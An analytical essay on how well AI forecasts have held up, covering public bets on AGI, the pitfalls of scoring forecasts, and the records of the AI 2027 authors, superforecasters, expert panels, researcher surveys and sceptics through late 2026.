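Suppose a scenario predicted that a test score would rise from 20 to 60 in a year, but it rose only to 46. Progress was then 26/40, or 65%, of the predicted pace. At that pace, later events in the scenario would be delayed in proportion. In *AI 2027*, AI research accelerates sharply from about January 2027, 21 months after the scenario was published. At 65% of the predicted pace, reaching that point would take 21/0.65 = 32 months, which gives December 2027.

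The score depends on how one averages the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo had fifteen numerical predictions for 2025, seven of them about computing power. Averaging by category, so that computing power counted once, gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred categories because they thought computing power was less central than what AI can do with it, which is reasonable. But by the same arithmetic, the choice can move the acceleration by almost a year, from about May 2027 at a pace of 84% to April 2028 at a pace of 58%.

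The result for one of the measures, METR's time horizons, depended on which *AI 2027* curve was used for comparison. The horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical *AI 2027* trajectory from the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error.

The method also assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order and that all of them will be late by the same proportion. If AI research stalls for lack of data, or suddenly speeds itself up, the pace in 2025 will be a poor guide to the pace in 2028. Because a scenario describes a single path without probabilities, nobody can use it to calculate how unlikely a pace of 65% was.

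### Bets and their terms

A bet forces people to agree on criteria, and its odds show roughly what they believe. Someone who risks a dollars to win b breaks even if their chance of winning is

a / (a + b).

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, so MacAskill's side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. The parties named the official data series and agreed to measure growth from the previous peak, so that a rebound from a recession won't count. They also agreed to count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

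These criteria measure economic growth well, but AGI could exist in 2033 without yet having caused that growth. The odds also give only a limit on each side's probability estimate, so Moll may think the chance is 15% or one in a million.

The odds in Gary Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage are even weaker evidence of what the bettors believe. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by then. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs to be 91% sure to break even, while Marcus needs only a 9% chance of winning. The two men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Each has also promised to give his stake to charity whatever happens, so the loser gives up only the right to choose the charity, which is a much weaker incentive than the sums suggest. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win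 the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett and Besiroglu, who both later accused Yudkowsky of telling unfalsifiable stories, bet against fast progress. They offered even odds that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones by the start of 2026. The milestones included a robot that reliably unloads a dishwasher and a score above 90% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both more than two years early. Barnett later thought the bet was bad even for someone who expected AGI late, because several milestones were much easier than they sounded. For example, guessing would score 25% on one multiple-choice test, so the 80% they had asked for did not show much competence.

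Barnett then took the other side in a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought enthusiasm for AI looked "more like a mass hysteria than a sensible reaction" after ChatGPT earned a D on his midterm exam. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan staked $500 in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on five of his six latest exams by January 2029. Three months later, GPT-4 took the midterm and scored 73 out of 100, an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that his reliance on the record of past technologies had "clearly failed" him. He did not concede, but he put his chance of winning at only 10–15%. An A in labour economics is far from AGI, but the bet led Caplan to state publicly how wrong he had been.

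### When money is a poor incentive

Bets work less well for distant events. One reader complained that the 2030 version of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer would tie up money for eight years to gain 33%. That is about 3.7% a year, before allowing for the chance of losing, and an index fund might return more. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested a series of two-year contracts to reduce the problem.

Another reader noticed a mismatch between the bet and the view it was meant to challenge. Barnett and Besiroglu were answering someone who gave dangerous AI a better than 30% chance within three to seven years. But their 2030 terms, which were 3 to 1 in their own favour, made sense only for someone more than 75% confident that AI would reach at least two milestones. They replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI and so should be far more likely, but a person could still have refused the bet without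 being a hypocrite.

A bet also needs two willing parties. When Elon Musk said in 2022 that he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus offered him a wager, and other people's contributions raised the stake to $500,000. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) report that Musk never replied. His silence is weak evidence that he lacked confidence in his forecast, because $500,000 is a trivial sum to him.

Someone who bets that AGI will kill everyone can't collect if they are right, so Caplan has the optimist pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Greg Colbourn later accepted similar terms for $250 (Caplan, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*).

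Such a bet is in effect a loan, which makes the implied probability hard to infer. Doubling the money over thirteen years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could earn nothing on the $100, he would break even at a 50% chance of doom. If he could safely earn 3% a year above inflation, the $100 would grow to $147, and he would break even at about 27%. The lender also has to trust the borrower to have the money in 2030, though someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet, in which the €10,000 went straight to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. The money could therefore do something Colbourn valued before the deadline at the end of 2027.

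Prediction markets have the same problems on a larger scale. Suppose a contract pays $1 after ten years if AGI has arrived by then. A trader who thinks the chance is 30% but could earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay only 0.30/1.04¹⁰, or about 20 cents. If the trader also expects a dollar to be worth half as much in a world with AGI, because everyone will be either rich or dead, the figure falls to about 10 cents. People who think the price is too low have little reason to correct it, so a price of 10 cents doesn't necessarily mean that traders think AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years.

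Metaculus avoids this problem by asking for probabilities without taking bets, though forecasters then risk only their reputation on the site. Its forecasts also depend heavily on each question's criteria. In July 2026, the median date was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" one.

### How scoring goes wrong

People who grade their own forecasts have a reason to be generous. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48% if partial hits count for nothing and 57% if they count for half. The report publishes a reason for every verdict, so readers can dispute the grades. In another of Caplan's bets, described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI transforms the world economy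 by the end of 2044, but Caplan himself decides whether it is plausible that this has happened.

Vague criteria cause trouble even between careful people. Christiano acknowledged in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he and Yudkowsky had variously spoken of an AI winning gold "by the end of 2025" and of an AI built before that summer's olympiad. A model built in October 2025 that could have won would have satisfied only the first. Very detailed criteria can fail in other ways. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out at length the rules of a $20,000 bet between Kurzweil and Kapor. But a trader on the play-money market *AGI When?* pointed out that companies train their models to be honest, and an honest machine would never convince a judge that it was human, so Kurzweil could lose for that reason.

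Forecasters can score well on easy questions without any skill. If only 5% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who says "5%" every time will have an average Brier penalty of 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual events. If half of the events happen, a forecaster who says "50%" every time will score 0.25. So a penalty of 0.06 on the first list is worse than no skill, while 0.20 on the second shows some skill. The State of AI Report similarly notes that it could have scored well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen.

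Graders can also count the same success many times. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that AI will pass ten tests, having given each pass twice the probability that a rival did. If the results were independent, they would favour the forecaster over the rival by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. But if one new model passed all ten because it was better at everything, the ratio may be closer to 2 to 1.

People also remember predictions selectively, with admirers recalling the successes and critics the worst failures. Someone who makes twenty independent predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true, has an 88% chance of getting at least one right, so admirers will probably have a success to recall even though most of the predictions were likely to fail.

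Finally, a grader may score a most likely year as if it were a median. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treats the scenario's year as a prediction that had failed before 2027 began. The invented forecaster from the start considered 2028 the most likely year but gave AGI only a 22% chance of arriving by the end of it. If 2028 passes without AGI, the right log penalty is −ln 0.78, or 0.25. Someone who mistook the mode for a median would assign −ln 0.50, or 0.69. Taggart and colleagues note that no penalty reliably rewards people for stating their most likely date honestly, although such penalties exist for medians. Forecasters who announce only a most likely year should therefore expect readers to grade them badly.

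### How to judge a public figure's record

1. Collect all the person's dated predictions in their original wording, before looking at how any of them turned out.
2. Write down the milestone, the deadline and the probability for each. Set aside the ones that nobody could check, and report how many there were.
3. Ask someone with no stake in the argument to decide the outcomes. A prediction that came true after its deadline is a miss, though it is worth noting how late it was.
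4. Group together the predictions that depended on the same event, and count each group once.
5. Where the person gave probabilities, calculate Brier or log penalties, and compare them with what a simple rule or a rival forecaster would have scored on the same questions. Where the person only said "likely" or "soon", choose one probability for each word and use it for everyone.
6. If the person's date for AGI is still in the future, score only the probability they gave to the years that have passed.
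7. Do the same for someone who predicted the opposite.

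## How accurate have recent AI forecasts and sceptical predictions been?

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast how far AI would advance by the end of that year. It found most of the 421 respondents through X and its own newsletter, so they were not typical of AI researchers or the public. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If people who expect AGI soon habitually exaggerate what AI is about to do, this group's forecasts for 2025 should have been too high.

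Most recent AI forecasts and sceptical predictions have not been accurate. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to compare the median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
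| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

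Where the table gives two starting values, the later one includes OpenAI's o3 model. The forecasters were nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern, and too low on the rest.

The forecasters were a little lucky with FrontierMath. The median forecast made before o3 came out was about 30% too low, and the median made after it was about 10% too high. The RE-Bench outcome is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from one Google model's attempts at five of the seven problems, and other companies' models might have done better.

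The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. AI Digest had given respondents a starting figure that was partly out of date, as the three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But even with the correct figure, the many respondents who expected revenue to double or triple would have guessed too low, because it grew 4.8 times.

More than a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five tests, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, which is reasonably good calibration. On revenue, only 58% did.

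The respondents were worse at predicting how dangerous OpenAI would consider its own models. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier penalty is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but the respondents underestimated how much AI would help people without expertise in biology.

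People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the five tests as people who expected them later. The second group scored slightly better on average, 0.06 against −0.01, with individual scores ranging from about −6 to 2. A difference at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

### When forecasters grade themselves

Unlike AI Digest's respondents, who did not choose their questions, the *AI 2027* forecasters wrote their own predictions, decided how to weigh them and in some cases estimated the outcomes too. They concluded that AI advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. This is fairly believable because it is unflattering to them, but some parts of their assessment are much easier to check than others.

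For example, they expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. They expected the leading company to be earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI was earning about $20 billion. Anyone can look up those figures. But they also marked themselves down on how much AI was speeding up research, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping when the scenario began. An outsider can't easily tell whether that grade is too harsh or too kind.

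Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on pace. They had predicted that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and considered this broadly accurate. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later put the lead at zero to two months. One reader complained that they had predicted "frequently updated" models without defining "frequently". The reader had imagined daily or weekly retraining, while Lifland and Kokotajlo counted more frequent releases.

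In August 2026 the group graded itself again and put the pace at roughly 70–90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that this calculation left out older predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025, so the miss on SWE-bench Verified no longer counted. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but a fair judgement of the forecasters' record has to include them. The group openly acknowledged other misses. The scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of that. It called its forecast of public concern about AI its biggest error.

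*AI 2027* underestimated AI company revenue. The scenario has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year by then, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, also has a mixed record. Investment in computing has grown faster than he projected. But he expected freely available models to fall far behind because companies would keep their best methods secret, and by mid-2026 Chinese models that anyone could download were only about three to six months behind. On a generous reading, he meant only that the very best models would stay private, which they have. That reading would undermine his policy advice, though, because protecting a model as a state secret is less useful if rivals can download something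 nearly as good within months. It is too early to judge his most important prediction, AGI by 2027.

The annual State of AI Report counts two of its ten predictions from 2025 as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses. Its success rate therefore depends on how partial hits are scored, and is 20% if they count for nothing and 45% if they count for half. One partial hit was a forecast that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. According to State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026), the opposition had materialised, but it was published before the November results.

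The State of AI Report has been better at predicting what companies would do (75%, with half credit) than geopolitics or investment (38% each), although it had graded only four predictions in each of those two areas. Many of its misses came true later. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

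Success rates also depend on who chooses the predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists one hit and four misses among its settled predictions, but the site deliberately collects the loudest public claims.

### Superforecasters and experts

Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity and nearer-term developments such as AI test scores. Neither group had any obvious reason to promote AGI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did on the first 38 questions to come due. These are the average probabilities each group had given to what AI went on to achieve.

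| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns gives 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the four results are not independent, because they all followed from the same rapid improvement in language models, so the fair figure is probably nearer to the ratio for a single question, between 2 and 4 to 1.

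The experts' advantage disappeared when the institute looked at all 38 questions. Both groups had been too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they expected more from technology in general.

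Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that current trends would continue. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow trends, which suit such methods. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the assumption that trends would continue.

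*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds of a larger project of the same name, which the institute started in 2025. The 339 experts came from companies, universities and policy organisations. Their median forecast was that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23% of them expected it to reach 90% by then. The public's median forecast was 50%. Todd reports that AI reached 94% in September 2026.

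The experts also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Two months later Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

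They might have made those mistakes because they knew little about AI before 2025, but the panel's forecasts in spring 2026 were also too low. On 20 April, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated a new Anthropic model's time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

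Forecasts of AI's programming ability were wrong in the same direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, by 2030. Todd says AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Todd has a stake in these results, having argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. But Todd was also on the panel and reports personal misses, including a forecast of a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Todd's median forecast for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may be too high. The panel was right not to expect large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

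The panel's answers about the general speed of progress are harder to grade. Murphy and colleagues reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030 and 28% to a "slow" one, in which AI stays close to its 2025 level. But the Forecasting Research Institute had asked panelists to predict what the panel would say in 2030, not what they thought would happen. The institute revised its report after titotal, the blogger who had examined *AI 2027*'s code, explained the error, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

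### What AI researchers expected

Surveys by AI Impacts are a better guide to how opinion has shifted, because the questions were almost the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two, which probably explains much of the change.

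The exact years depend partly on the analysts' choices. Each researcher gave only three pairs of dates and probabilities, so the analysts have to fit a curve to each researcher's answers and then combine thousands of curves into one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. The 13-year shift is probably more reliable than either date, provided that the analysts treated both sets of answers alike.

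Critics also worry that optimists are more likely to answer such surveys. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked for this in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. The researchers surveyed gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do several specific tasks by 2028, including building a website that processes payments and fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further for some purpose). AI can very probably do both already, since METR's latest tests include much longer programming tasks.

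If the researchers' median forecasts were unbiased, about half of the milestones should arrive early and half late, so a grader would need to check the whole list before concluding that the researchers had been too cautious.

In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers answered a later version of the survey. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium problem was about 2054, 28 years later than it happened. If optimists were overrepresented in the survey, AI researchers as a whole underestimated AI's mathematical ability by even more.

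### How the sceptics did

Sceptics publish dated predictions less often, so there is less to grade. Gary Marcus is an exception, with 25 predictions for 2025. The first was that AGI would not arrive that year, and he also expected AI agents to remain unreliable. He was right about both, but this doesn't show that his view of AI is better than that of most people who expect AGI soon, because *AI 2027* also described unreliable agents in 2025 and hardly anyone apart from Elon Musk had predicted AGI by then.

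Marcus and the optimists did disagree about mathematics. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict that AI would soon make great progress on open problems. Todd reports that Marcus called this forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt has turned out to be right about mathematics, though it is too early to judge his prediction of AGI by 2030.

In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on its own test. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes this result and withdraws a sceptical judgement from the year before, though de Neufville now works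 with a company that sells AI forecasts. In September Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, still put professionals slightly ahead on Metaculus. By November Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considered AI equal to or better than the best people on traditional questions. Cowen's prediction was much closer than Silver's, although Silver could dispute which forecasters count as the best.

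Some sceptics wrote in 2025 that AGI would not arrive by 2030 or 2032, and one put the chance well below 0.1%. Neither deadline has passed, but the sceptics relied heavily on what AI could not do at the time, and we can check whether it still can't do those things.

| What sceptics pointed to in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy | GPT-6 Astra scored 66% on the next version with the standard tools |
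| AI had never made an original discovery | No longer true in mathematics |
| AI was bad at using a computer and would not improve quickly | Scores on OSWorld rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in 2025 |
| Most experts thought AGI was nearer 50 or 100 years away than 5 or 10 | The median expert now says 2050, if it arrives this century |
| AI had little visible effect on the economy | Still true of employment and growth overall |
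| Most researchers doubted that larger language models alone would lead to AGI | Not settled |

The sceptics described AI in 2025 mostly accurately, but they wrongly treated several of its weaknesses as signs of a deep limit, and some of those weaknesses lasted only about a year. Anyone who based a 0.1% estimate on them should now raise it. The economic evidence has held up better. If AI could do most office work cheaply and reliably, employers would probably be using it enough to show in national statistics, though they might need a few years to get there.

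### From near-term accuracy to AGI dates

The people who forecast the last few years best do not agree about AGI. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the long-run risks to humanity. AI Digest's results bear more directly on dates, and respondents who expected human-level machines early did about as well as those who expected them late.

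Epoch AI suggests one reason is that people disagree about how well the tests measure progress towards AGI. It calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil.

The tournament also contained a question about AGI itself, namely whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that it existed. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Suppose a reader originally trusted the two groups equally, and so gave it 5%. If the AI results so far favour the experts by 3 to 1, the reader's estimate becomes

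0.75 × 9% + 0.25 × 1% = 7%.

Even trusting the experts completely would raise the estimate only to 9%. But both groups underestimated AI, so the right figure may be higher than either group's, and their record on test scores isn't enough to tell how much higher.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its newer panel when it expected AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A majority of the panel also had to agree that such a system existed. However, a footnote describes a stricter standard, top human performance.

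Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' probability of AGI reaches 50% when their conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.50/0.80). Their conditional probabilities were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts that point around 2057. The same arithmetic gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. These figures are only approximate, because the calculation treats the median answers as if one person had given them all.

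These groups' time-horizon forecast for December nearly came true in May, which is a reason to expect AGI sooner than they do. How much sooner depends on why they chose such late dates. Panelists who underestimated how fast test scores would grow should move their dates much earlier. Others may expect long delays between a high score and reliable work in every profession, and they have less reason to change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewee compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He was explaining that driverless cars would spread slowly even if the technology worked, because each city has its own regulations.

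The revenue figures count somewhat against this explanation. Customers were paying for AI sooner than even AI Digest's enthusiasts expected, so its usefulness was growing along with its test scores. Todd puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July 2026. But American employers alone pay more than $10 trillion a year in wages, so predicting the automation of most office work from AI's sales still means extending the trend many times beyond the range over which forecasts have been tested.
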